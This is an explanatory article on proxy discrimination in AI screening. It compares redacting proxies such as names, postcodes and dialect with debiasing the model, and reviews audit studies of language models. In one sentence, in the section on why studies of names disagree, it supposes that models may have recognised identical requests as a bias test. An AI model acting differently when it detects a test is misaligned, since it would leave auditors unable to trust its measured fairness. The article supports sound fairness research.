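# Isolating protected-attribute proxies versus training models to ignore them: two defences against proxy discrimination

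## What is proxy discrimination, and what are the two defences against it?

Proxy discrimination means treating people differently by race, sex or another legally protected characteristic through details that stand in for it, such as a name, an address or a way of speaking. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, give redlining as the classic deliberate case: after mid-twentieth-century laws barred American banks and insurers from considering race, many of them refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods instead. A scoring model can produce much the same pattern without anyone intending it, if the neighbourhood helps to predict the outcome the model's owner is interested in. The two main defences are isolation, which keeps chosen details away from the part of the system that decides, and in-model debiasing, which lets that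 part see the details but changes the model so that they do not affect its output.

Keisha Robinson, an invented applicant, applies to manage the front desk of a hotel in Atlanta. Her application gives her name, her postcode and a degree from Spelman College, a historically Black college for women. In her cover letter she writes of her current job, "I been running this desk since 2019", which is ordinary African American English. The employer's software deletes her stated race and sex and passes everything else to a model, which gives her a score of 61 out of 100. The employer interviews people who score above 70.

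Race and sex are protected attributes, which means the law forbids or limits decisions based on them. Her name, postcode, college and sentence are proxies, details that are not protected themselves but carry information about a protected attribute. Her college carries information about both race and sex. The model that returned the 61 is the decision component, the part of a system that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects a person. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether her race affected it, because she may just have less experience than the people who got 75.

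### Why deleting the race field is not enough

Computer scientists call the employer's precaution "fairness through unawareness", and few rate it highly. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject it because data contain redundant encodings, which are ways of predicting a protected attribute from the other fields. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) reports a second common criticism, that dropping the attribute can make predictions worse for every group.

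A redundant encoding can consist of many details that each reveal very little. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, uses the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when the chapter was written. One visit is very weak evidence of sex, but a whole browsing history contains many such clues, which together can identify a person's sex fairly well.

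Suppose the averages of two equal-sized groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of *k* details, which are normally distributed and independent of one another within each group. The best guess of a person's group from one detail is right 54 percent of the time. Adding up *k* details multiplies the gap between the group averages by *k* but the spread only by √*k*, so accuracy becomes Φ(0.1√*k*), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Accuracy is 84 percent with 100 details and about 98 percent with 400. If a model was using the race field and the employer deletes it, training on the remaining details can therefore produce practically the same model.

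One reason a model might learn to put weight on race is label bias, meaning systematic unfairness in the past decisions or ratings on which it trains. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that a model may learn to reject women or Black applicants if the employer has consistently turned down people with degrees from women's or historically Black colleges. Something similar happened at a British medical school in the 1980s. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, describes how the school used its earlier admission files to build a program for sorting applications, which then discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the human selectors apparently had.

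In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by deliberately damaging training data. Across seven datasets, they removed members of the disadvantaged group, changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and made the proxies stronger or weaker, while leaving the test data unchanged. Removing group members did less harm than the literature suggests, but proxies combined with label bias could do far more. This fits the mechanism, because biased labels make group membership useful for predicting the training labels, and proxies allow a model to infer that membership.

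A model can also learn to use proxies when its labels are unbiased. Prince and Schwarcz are mostly concerned with cases where the records are accurate and the protected attribute really does predict the outcome, as genetic risk predicts an insurer's claims. They argue that if no permitted data measure the same thing more directly, a model will inevitably find proxies, and barring the obvious ones just leads it to less obvious ones. But where an employer can measure the relevant quality directly, say by testing how applicants handle a double-booked room, a proxy improves a model's predictions less.

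The textbook argument about redundant encodings assumes that each detail is an independent clue. In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) checked this argument against the health records of more than five million American patients. They report their results as AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of a group than to a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction.

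Cheng and colleagues first predicted race from names and addresses alone, which gave an AUC of 0.893 when they weighted each racial group equally. Adding more than a thousand further features, including age, insurance, allergies, vital signs, diagnoses and procedures, raised the AUC to 0.907. No model without the name and address data performed as well as the models that had it.

This is encouraging, up to a point, for anyone who wants to delete proxies. In these records, a couple of strong proxies held most of the information about race, and the next thousand details largely repeated one another. The same may not hold for other kinds of data, such as cover letters. A single rich input can also be a strong proxy. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which models recovered patients' self-reported race from X-ray images with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. The size of the problem therefore depends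 on what the file contains and can't be judged from the number of fields alone.

### Reacting to a marker, or reconstructing the attribute

Robinson's race could have lowered her score in two ways. The model might react to a single marker, such as the name "Keisha". Or it might in effect infer her race from the combination of the college, the postcode, the sentence and a dozen less notable details, each of which has little effect on the score alone. The model could do this without containing anything labelled "race".

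The usual test for a reaction to a marker is a correspondence audit, in which the auditor submits applications identical except for a marker of group membership and compares the decisions. Suppose an auditor submits Robinson's application once under her own name and once as Emily Robinson, and the scores are 61 and 68. The difference is due to the name, since nothing else changed. But this audit can't detect discrimination based on the rest of the file, which is the same in both copies. If the model had already picked up everything it could use from the rest of the file, both copies would get 61 and the audit would find nothing, even though a white applicant with the same experience and a different college might have got 68.

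What a detail could reveal is also distinct from what a model does with it. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) compares two sentences: that a ZIP code "is a proxy for race in lending", and that a credit model "uses zip code as a proxy for race". The first is about correlation, which Tschantz calls capacity. The second is about use, and establishing it takes evidence about the model. Capacity alone is easy to show, because so many details correlate with race in some population that an auditor who searched for correlations could call almost any detail a proxy.

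Prince and Schwarcz use a narrower definition, under which a practice is proxy discrimination only if it is useful to the decision-maker at least partly *because* it disproportionately harms the protected group. Their example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic testing for cancer risk. Membership would probably stop predicting claims once the model controlled for applicants' genes, so the insurer is discriminating by proxy on genetic information. Membership would probably still predict claims after controlling for race, so under this definition the insurer is not discriminating by proxy on race, even if Black customers pay more.

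Barocas and Selbst describe a company called Evolv, which found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of how soon an employee would quit. Distance also correlates with race, because American cities are segregated. If long commutes wear people out whatever their race, then by the same test using distance in hiring is not proxy discrimination in the narrow sense, though it may well shut out Black applicants. The broader sense, which covers any differential treatment by protected attribute through proxies, whatever the reason, suits a comparison of defences better, because an audit can show that a detail changes a score but can rarely show why the detail was useful.

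### The two defences on one application

Isolation means designing the system so that chosen proxies never reach the component that makes the decision. Before the model scores Robinson, the software might replace her name with a number, drop her postcode, turn "Spelman College" into "accredited bachelor's degree" and rewrite her sentence as "I have run this desk since 2019".

With in-model debiasing, the employer or its vendor leaves the application unchanged and instead instructs, trains or edits the model so that proxies in the application do not affect its decision. They might tell the model to disregard names, train it on pairs of applications that differ only in the name until both applications in a pair get the same score, or alter the numbers inside it that track race.

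Each defence makes a promise that fits in a sentence:

- **Isolation:** the chosen proxies, and anything that would reveal them, never reach the decision component, so its output cannot depend on them.
- **In-model debiasing:** the decision component receives the proxies, and its output would be the same if they had been different and the rest of the application had not.

In symbols, let *p* be the chosen proxies and *x* the rest of the application. Under isolation the score is *f*(*x*), so the model never receives *p*. Under in-model debiasing the score is *f*(*x*, *p*), and training is meant to ensure that *f*(*x*, *p*) = *f*(*x*, *p*′) for every *x* and every pair of values *p* and *p*′. If both defences work, the scores depend only on *x* in either case. Isolation works for any model, provided that *x* is free of *p*, and an engineer can check it by looking at the inputs. Debiasing is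 harder to verify because it depends on how one particular model behaves on every possible application, and testers can only try some of them.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Private Again*, call protection by isolation "structural rather than behavioral". Their example is shoppers who buy through anonymous AI agents, so the retailer has no data from which to infer their race. They add that a delivery address or a device fingerprint might be enough to undo this protection. A job applicant is much less protected than these shoppers. The hotel has to learn something about Robinson to judge her, and her work history, volunteering and turns of phrase may all be proxies that nobody put on the list.

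The best argument for in-model debiasing is that complete isolation would leave nothing to score if every useful detail correlates with race. Yang and Dobbie propose two statistical corrections that remove both the direct and the proxy effects of race from a prediction, and show that they work even when all the inputs correlate with race. Debiasing might also let a model keep the part of a detail that matters for the job. For example, Robinson's degree is evidence of both her education and her race, and isolation has to remove or blur both.

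Isolation can mean giving up a useful predictor. Evolv removed commuting distance, one of its best predictors, because it knew that distance could stand in for race, while other companies went on using it. Barocas and Selbst do not think there is any obvious way to decide how strongly a detail must correlate with a protected attribute before it is worrying, or how relevant it must be to justify keeping it anyway. In-model debiasing raises the same problem, since somebody still has to choose which details the model should ignore.

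### Two legal theories

Disparate treatment is the US legal theory that a person was treated differently because of a protected attribute. It covers an employer who marks Robinson down for being Black, whether directly or by deliberately using her postcode as a proxy for race.

Under the US legal theory of disparate impact, a neutral rule can be unlawful, regardless of intent, if it harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. The outcome depends on the size of the harm, whether the rule serves a real job need, and whether a less harmful rule would have worked as well.

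Isolation most directly addresses disparate treatment. A model that never received Robinson's name, or anything revealing it, cannot have marked her down for it. Isolation offers much less protection against disparate impact, because the remaining details can still lead the model to reject more Black applicants than white ones. In-model debiasing has the same limitation when it only makes a model ignore names, since neither defence then constrains selection rates.

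Some debiasing methods do aim at group outcomes, but they generally require data on who belongs to which group, at least during training. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, explains that avoiding disparate treatment means ignoring the protected attribute, while avoiding disparate impact means considering it. Cofone proposes modifying the training data instead of merely blocking or allowing the attribute. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, trace the tension to two ideas of what discrimination law is for. One is that decision-makers should not classify people by race at all (anticlassification), and the other is that the law should help groups that society has kept down (antisubordination).

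### Looking inside the model

A correspondence audit examines only a model's inputs and outputs. Other tests examine the numbers that the model computes on the way to its answer. The numbers computed by the model's layers are called its internal activations. A text embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that a model produces from a passage of text, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. An embedding is usually an activation, or an average of several, taken from near the end of the model. Many screening systems compare the embedding of a CV with that of a job advertisement.

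Embeddings and activations can both carry a protected attribute that no longer appears in the words. To test for this, a researcher collects the embeddings or activations for many applicants whose race is known, trains a separate classifier to predict race from them, and reports the AUC on applicants it has not seen. This measures leakage, the degree to which a protected attribute can be predicted from what a component receives or produces. An AUC near 0.5 shows only that the kind of classifier the researcher tried does little better than chance, and a more flexible one might do better. A high AUC establishes capacity in Tschantz's sense but does not establish use, because Robinson's race may be predictable from the model's activations and still make no difference to the 61.

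## How do models respond to names, addresses and dialect?

A correspondence audit can measure directly whether a proxy changes a decision. Economists ran such audits on human employers long before language models such as ChatGPT began to screen applications. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious CVs in reply to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. CVs with distinctively Black names had a callback rate of 6.5 percent. The rate for CVs with distinctively White names was about 3.2 percentage points, or 50 percent, higher.

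Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large US Employers*, did the same on a much larger scale, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Black name lowered the callback rate in that experiment by 2.1 percentage points overall. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives 1.6 points for comparisons within the same employer and type of job.

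### Names in yes-or-no decisions

Gao and colleagues had language models screen candidates for 6,007 real American entry-level job advertisements. They generated four pairs of candidate profiles for each advertisement. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. A prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" to advance the candidate to a phone screen or "no" to reject them. The team ran the resulting 24,024 complete pairs through each of 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026.

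If both profiles in a pair get the same answer, the names made no difference there, so the statistical test uses only the mixed pairs. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate advanced, and *c* the number in which only the Black-named candidate did. The gap in callback rates is (*b* − *c*)/24,024. If names had no systematic effect, mixed pairs would fall either way about equally often, like tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that:

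χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo the value is about 186, and for GPT-5.4-mini it is 0.6. Five of the models give an idea of the range:

| Model | Released | "Yes" answers | Only White-named candidate advanced (*b*) | Only Black-named candidate advanced (*c*) | Gap in favour of White names (points) |
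|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of the 14 models that favoured White names. Nine of the later models favoured Black names by a statistically significant margin, between 0.37 and 3.01 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models tested for gender favoured women, with the largest gap, 5.80 points, in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini showed no gap on either race or gender.

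GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 percentage points is similar in size to the human one, but the model accepted nine candidates in ten, rejecting roughly 10 percent of Black-named candidates and 8 percent of White-named ones. The employers in Boston and Chicago called back fewer than one applicant in ten, so a gap of two or three points was a much larger share of their callbacks.

Names can also affect individual answers when the average gap is zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two profiles in 7.4 percent of pairs, compared with 5.8 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo, but the differences cancelled out on average. Some of them may be random. Gao and colleagues used the setting meant to make a model's answers repeatable, but they didn't submit the same profile twice as a control, and Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that the setting doesn't guarantee repeatability.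 If names caused any of the differences, individual applicants are still winning and losing callbacks because of their names.

These profiles were short and synthetic, whereas Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) used real application files for teaching jobs in a large American school district in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*. According to their earlier working paper, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, they obtained 1,373 applications from a Texas district through a public records request and kept the 801 that included both a CV and a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each file, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, by changing the name, title and pronouns. They also replaced the applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, so that the real college would not conflict with the new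 name. The model read the CV and the interview transcript, summarised the candidate and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

The models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. According to Gaebler and colleagues' *Supplemental Material*, which covers eleven models, the differences in ratings would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, with the largest differences if the district hired only top-rated candidates. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when the team reworded the prompt, left out the interviews or told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance. It also persisted when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, to check whether the model was choosing teachers to suit the pupils.

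Both teams suggest that post-training is the cause. After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on examples and ratings of good answers, partly to stop it producing racist or sexist output, and this training may have overcorrected. The explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it. A proper test would compare the same model before and after post-training on the same applications. Gao and colleagues instead compared finished models, which also differ in size and training data.

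The claim that the gap reversed direction between 2023 and 2024 is even less certain, because it rests on a single model from 2023. Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured minority candidates, while Gao and colleagues found the opposite, though the two teams may have used different versions of the model. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) also lists a 2023 audit in which Claude 2.0 favoured women and minorities. The direction of the gap may therefore depend as much on the task as on the date.

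### Why studies of names disagree

Several studies from 2024 found that models favoured White names, but these studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 study, which they summarise in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), reported the most dramatic figures. They added names to 554 CVs and used three embedding models to measure how similar each CV was to each of 571 job descriptions. They selected the top 10 percent of CVs for each job and tested whether one group appeared among them significantly more often than another. White names were selected significantly more often in 85.1 percent of these tests and Black names in 8.6 percent. Black men's names were never selected significantly more often than White men's.

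The 85.1 percent is a share of tests, so it doesn't mean the models picked White candidates 85 percent of the time. Wilson and Caliskan also chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black male names, to mirror the American population. That makes the simulation more realistic, but an embedding model may treat common names differently from rare ones regardless of the race they suggest. Unlike a chatbot, an embedding model never answers questions about a candidate, so training chatbots to give fair answers may not make embedding models any fairer.

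The form of the question can also matter. Lukk gave 14 models 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, and varied the names. When the models rated requests one at a time on a five-point scale, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants. When the same models ranked several requests together, the Black advantage disappeared and Asian claimants ranked 0.067 of a place below White claimants. Both effects are small, but only the second favours White claimants.

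Lukk also found that the typical model split $10,000 equally every time among people whose requests were identical except for their names. When the requests described different circumstances, it did so in only 2 percent of cases, and the average gap between White and other claimants grew from $36 to $121. The models may have recognised the identical requests as a test of bias, or they may simply have treated identical requests identically, as a fair judge would.

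Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and the reversal did not appear. None of their 36 comparisons between racial groups was statistically significant after correction. Black applicants had an advantage of 0.047 points in the models' ratings, about half of what Lukk found. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to the largest effect of race on the rankings.

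A null result is informative only if the test could have detected an effect, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in their data to see whether they could find them. They could detect the larger ones, but not reliably those as small as the effects in dispute. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk found for Asian claimants, but they could not do so in lending or triage.

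A model can favour a group in one task and disfavour it in another. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's callback rate was 1.85 points higher for women than for men. Keita and colleagues asked the same model to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions, and its estimates averaged $899 higher for the male versions. All five models they tested gave men higher estimates, by 1 to 3 percent.

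The comparison doesn't fully isolate gender, because the male CVs also contained words like "technical" where the female ones had words like "understanding". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four prompted to act as a senior expert. Nghiem and colleagues (2024) had used names to find a similar split in GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B, which favoured women when choosing among candidates but gave them lower salaries when judging them one by one.

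The details of the prompt can have larger effects than any of these. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates once they added realistic context. If a hotel uses a 2026 model with a short prompt and a yes-or-no answer, the best guess is that Keisha Robinson's first name would change her chances by a few points at most, and would be more likely to raise them than lower them. A hotel that uses a longer prompt, or asks for a ranking or a salary, would need to run its own audit.

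### Addresses

There is much less evidence about addresses. Gaebler and colleagues removed applicants' addresses by hand before giving the files to the models. Gao and colleagues changed only the name, and Lukk also used names as the only signal of race.

The nearest thing to an address test is a control condition in Vohra and Ravikiran's study. They asked models to rank applicants whose names suggested the same race and sex and who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models ranked them equal every time. This is weak evidence that neighbourhoods don't matter, because the researchers had deliberately matched the neighbourhoods to make them irrelevant. The same models also ranked otherwise identical applicants equal every time when the names suggested different races, so a tie in this format would be likely whatever the detail.

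Addresses need a better test than this because, together with names, they held most of the information about race in the patient records that Cheng and colleagues studied. People also seem to use location as a proxy for race. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, describe a 2006 study of the home insurance market by Squires and Chadwick, in which Black callers were asked about the location of their neighbourhood significantly earlier in the call than White callers were.

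A postcode is harder to swap than a name, because swapping it usually changes something else that might matter. An auditor who moved Robinson from a mostly Black part of Atlanta to a mostly White one might also shorten her commute and give her richer neighbours. If her score then rose from 61 to 66, any of the three changes could be the reason. The auditor would need pairs of postcodes with different racial make-ups but similar incomes and the same distance from the hotel, and a segregated city may not have many. Mortgage lending is harder still to audit this way, because the location also affects how much the property is worth.

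### Dialect

Researchers have studied dialect much more thoroughly, and the results are worse than those for names. The main study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), adapts the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' characters.

Hofmann and colleagues started with 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into Standard American English, the variety that American schools and employers generally treat as correct. They put each text into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded how probable the model considered various next words, such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompt never mentions race and the two texts mean the same thing, so any consistent difference must come from the dialect.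 For each word, one can average the following quantity over all the pairs of texts:

log [ *P*(word | African American English text) / *P*(word | Standard American English text) ]

A positive average means the dialect makes the word more likely. An average of 0.2, for example, means the word is about 22 percent more likely.

They applied this method to 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models associated African American English with words more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded among Americans since the 1930s. They also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 percent of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in Standard American English. When the defendant was guilty of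 first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7 percent of the time for African American English and 22.8 percent for Standard American English. Real courts don't decide cases on one tweet, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in practice, but the difference was in the same direction for almost every model.

When the prompt named African Americans explicitly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described them in entirely positive terms. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model trained without human feedback (a common form of post-training in which people rate a model's answers). GPT-3.5 described African Americans much more favourably when the prompt named them, but its associations with African American English were not significantly different from GPT-3's. This comparison is closer to a before-and-after test of post-training than anything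 in the studies of names, although the two models may differ in other ways. It suggests that post-training can correct a model's response to one signal of race without changing its response to another.

Robinson's sentence, "I been running this desk since 2019", uses "been" for "have been", one of eight features of African American English that the team examined separately. Each feature brought out the stereotypes on its own, some much more strongly than others.

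Newer models show the same split between names and dialect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts. All 19 were more likely to rate a person hireable when a Black name replaced a White one, by an average of 3 percentage points. They were all less likely to do so when African American English replaced Standard American English, by an average of 30 points, and this difference was statistically significant in 14 models. The change in dialect also reduced the share of texts rated professional in tone by 77 points.

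The ten-to-one ratio between the two effects on hireability is only a rough guide. Törnberg tested the names in 211 short biographies but the dialect in only 15 pairs of self-introductions, and added features of African American English systematically. An applicant like Robinson, with one such feature in a formal letter, might lose much less. The question about professional tone may also not measure prejudice against the writer, since a model might answer it by checking how formal the text is. The question about hireability is less affected by this problem, and its answers show an effect in the same direction.

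Three other studies broadly agree, though none of them measured hiring decisions:

- Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the African American English versions worse, and the gap generally grew when they rated both versions together. In DeepSeek-V3 it grew by 52 percent on average, but some other versions of Llama did not show this consistently.
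- Abdullah and Orji tested ten models on descriptions of tenants, neighbours and roommates. African American English made negative adjectives more likely, but the effects were small, and only modestly larger than those from swapping trivial details such as whether a person likes red or blue.
- Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, examined reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training. These often gave lower scores to texts in African American English and matched human preferences less accurately on them, so post-training may itself add to the problem.

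Comparing dialects side by side has the opposite effect from comparing names. Identical applications under different names are easy to treat equally, and most models do so. But when a model sees the same sentence in two dialects, it may mistake the difference for one of quality and mark one version down.

The models may simply be bad at reading the dialect. Abdullah and Orji found that the varieties of English that models predicted least well also attracted the most negative adjectives, though they compared only four varieties. Sometimes a dialect made opposites such as "dirty" and "clean" both more likely, which looks more like misreading than prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues have fairly good evidence against this explanation. They tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain their results. They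 also found that larger models were better at processing African American English but associated it with stronger stereotypes. Applicants lose out in either case, but better reading comprehension would be enough to fix the problem only if the cause is misreading.

### What a swap leaves untested

All of these audits can miss discrimination based on the rest of the file. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a system that deletes names and pronouns before scoring would pass any audit that swaps names, and they say that passing would offer only "limited assurances". Törnberg's results suggest that this is a real risk. If the hotel tested its model on names alone, it might find a small advantage for Black applicants and conclude that the model would not disadvantage Robinson, even if the sentence in her cover letter kept her from getting an interview.

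Keita and colleagues note that a name suggests something about a person's education, income and citizenship as well as their race. A gap between a model's responses to Emily and Keisha might therefore partly reflect assumptions about class.

An auditor can change several markers at once, as Keita and colleagues did with names, pronouns, memberships and descriptive words. This covers more of the ways a model might recognise a group, but makes it harder to tell which marker changed the model's response. Some markers, such as membership of a professional society, may also be relevant to the job. The auditor still has to think of each marker in advance.

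## How can a proxy be kept out of a decision component?

To isolate a decision component, an employer has to choose which part of the system may read the whole application and what that part may pass on. The table applies five designs to Keisha Robinson's application, starting with the least restrictive.

| Design | What sees the raw file | What reaches the component that scores her |
|---|---|---|
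| Dropping fields | The software that processes the form | Everything except the deleted boxes, including her whole letter |
| Redacting free text | A redaction program or a clerk | Her letter and CV, with placeholders for her name, postcode and college |
| Rewriting dialect | A language model that rewrites text | The same documents in Standard American English |
| Passing an approved list | A person or model that fills in a form | A few job-related entries, such as "front-desk experience: 7 years" |
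| Separating reader and decider | A reading component with its own account and storage | Only messages that pass a check, with no way to fetch anything else |

The hotel already drops fields. This takes almost no effort, but Robinson's name also appears at the foot of her letter and in her email address.

Redaction means removing or neutralising listed details in a document before passing it on, and the hard part is finding them all. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that removes signs of race from police reports. It searches for the names of every street and neighbourhood in the district and of the people listed on the report's cover sheet, and it uses name-recognition software to catch the rest. Extra rules stop it from deleting every "main" just because the district has a Main Street, and make it remove "Black" from "Black male" but not from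 "black jacket". It replaces the removed details with labels such as "[Victim 1]", because a reader who sees only black bars can't tell who hit whom.

Language models can now remove signs of a protected attribute from text. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel used them to remove signs of gender from 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. One model copied each CV, essay and reference, marking signs of the applicant's gender and giving neutral, male and female alternatives for each. A second model looked for signs that the first had missed. Ordinary code then confirmed that removing the markers restored the original text exactly, so any other change by the model would have been detected. The researchers told the model to leave nursing, engineering and ballet in the text, although all three carry information about gender.

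An approved list passes on only what someone has chosen to allow, so it removes Robinson's volunteering and turns of phrase even if nobody recognises them as proxies, whereas redaction removes only what someone thought to exclude. Applicants lose out if the form has no place for their best evidence, which may happen if Robinson once found rooms elsewhere for forty guests after a burst pipe. The list can be long, however, and Isley and colleagues drew up 396 measures with the programme's admissions staff. An entry that calls for judgement, such as "writes clearly: 3 out of 5", can still pass the reader's reaction to Robinson's dialect to the decision component, as can any other summary.

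Separating the reader from the decider is mainly a way to enforce the other designs, which all fail if the decision component can open the original file. In a strict version, the two components run under different accounts, and the decision component's account cannot open the folder of applications. A filter between them accepts only messages in an agreed format, such as a whole number of years between 0 and 50, and rejects free text. Offices can do something similar by having one person redact the file and another decide.

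### The condition for redaction

Isley and colleagues give an exact condition for successful redaction. Let *x* be an application, let *T*(*x*, *g*) be the same application with its marker changed to suggest group *g*, and let *ρ* be the redactor. The redactor works for that marker if

*ρ*(*T*(*x*, *g*)) = *ρ*(*x*) for every application *x* and every group *g*

In words, the redacted text must be the same whichever version of the marker the original held. Suppose *T* changes only the first name, with *B* standing for "Keisha" and *W* for "Emily", and let *h* be any rule that turns a redacted application into a score. The effect of the name on the score is then

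*h*(*ρ*(*T*(*x*, *B*))) − *h*(*ρ*(*T*(*x*, *W*))) = *h*(*ρ*(*x*)) − *h*(*ρ*(*x*)) = 0

This holds for any *h*, so the name could not affect the score even if the model were openly racist. If the model's answers vary at random, two runs might still give different scores, but the name would not change the probability of any score. The hotel could therefore replace its scoring model without repeating the test for names.

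Both versions of an application must be exactly the same after redaction. A redactor that covers each name with a bar as long as the name fails, because "Keisha" has six letters and "Emily" has five. A redactor that recognises common White names more reliably than Black ones fails more seriously, because the names it leaves in the text will be disproportionately Black. An employer can check this condition without running the scoring model, by redacting both versions of many applications and comparing the results character by character.

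The guarantee covers only what *T* changes. A redactor that removes "Keisha" and leaves "Spelman College" meets the condition for names. Isley and colleagues trained a simple model to predict applicants' gender from embeddings of their documents, and its AUC was 0.996 before redaction and 0.812 afterwards. Redaction had removed names, pronouns and other listed markers, but the remaining (residual) proxies still gave a good indication of gender.

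Gaebler and colleagues redacted more than that from the teaching job applications they studied, including the applicant's college and any mention of a husband, wife, children or ethnic background. Language models could still infer applicants' race and gender accurately. Redaction also made little difference to the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. The model may have been using the remaining proxies, but this result doesn't establish that. Its response to names was small even before redaction, so removing them could not have changed selection rates much, and the groups may also have differed in their qualifications.

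### What a redacted file can reveal

Even when a redacted file contains residual proxies, there is a limit on what the decision component can get out of it. Let *A* be the protected attribute, *X* the raw file, *R* the redacted file and *D* the decision. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *R*) measures, in bits, how much seeing *R* reduces uncertainty about *A*. If the redactor works only from *X* and the decision component works only from *R*, then

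*I*(*A*; *D*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *X*)

By the data-processing inequality, processing a file can remove information about Robinson's race but cannot add any, so a component that receives only the redacted file gets no information about her race beyond what that file contains. A more capable model may infer more from that information. It might have learned, for example, that a scholarship on her CV goes mainly to Black students. But this general knowledge helps it infer her race only because the redactor left the scholarship in.

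Bits are hard to relate to hiring, but a similar argument gives a limit in percentage points. Suppose half the applicants are Black and half White, and the best possible guess of an applicant's race from the redacted file is right with probability *a*. Now take any decision rule, and suppose it selects White applicants at rate *u* and Black applicants at rate *v*. Someone could use the rule to guess race, by guessing that everyone selected is White and everyone rejected is Black. Those guesses would be right with probability (*u* + 1 − *v*)/2, which can't be more than *a*. It follows that

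*u* − *v* ≤ 2*a* − 1

If the best guess of race from the redacted file is right 54 percent of the time, selection rates can't differ by more than 8 points. If it is right 84 percent of the time, as with the hundred weak clues discussed earlier, the limit is 68 points. Redaction therefore places a tight limit on group differences in selection only when the redacted file contains very little information about race.

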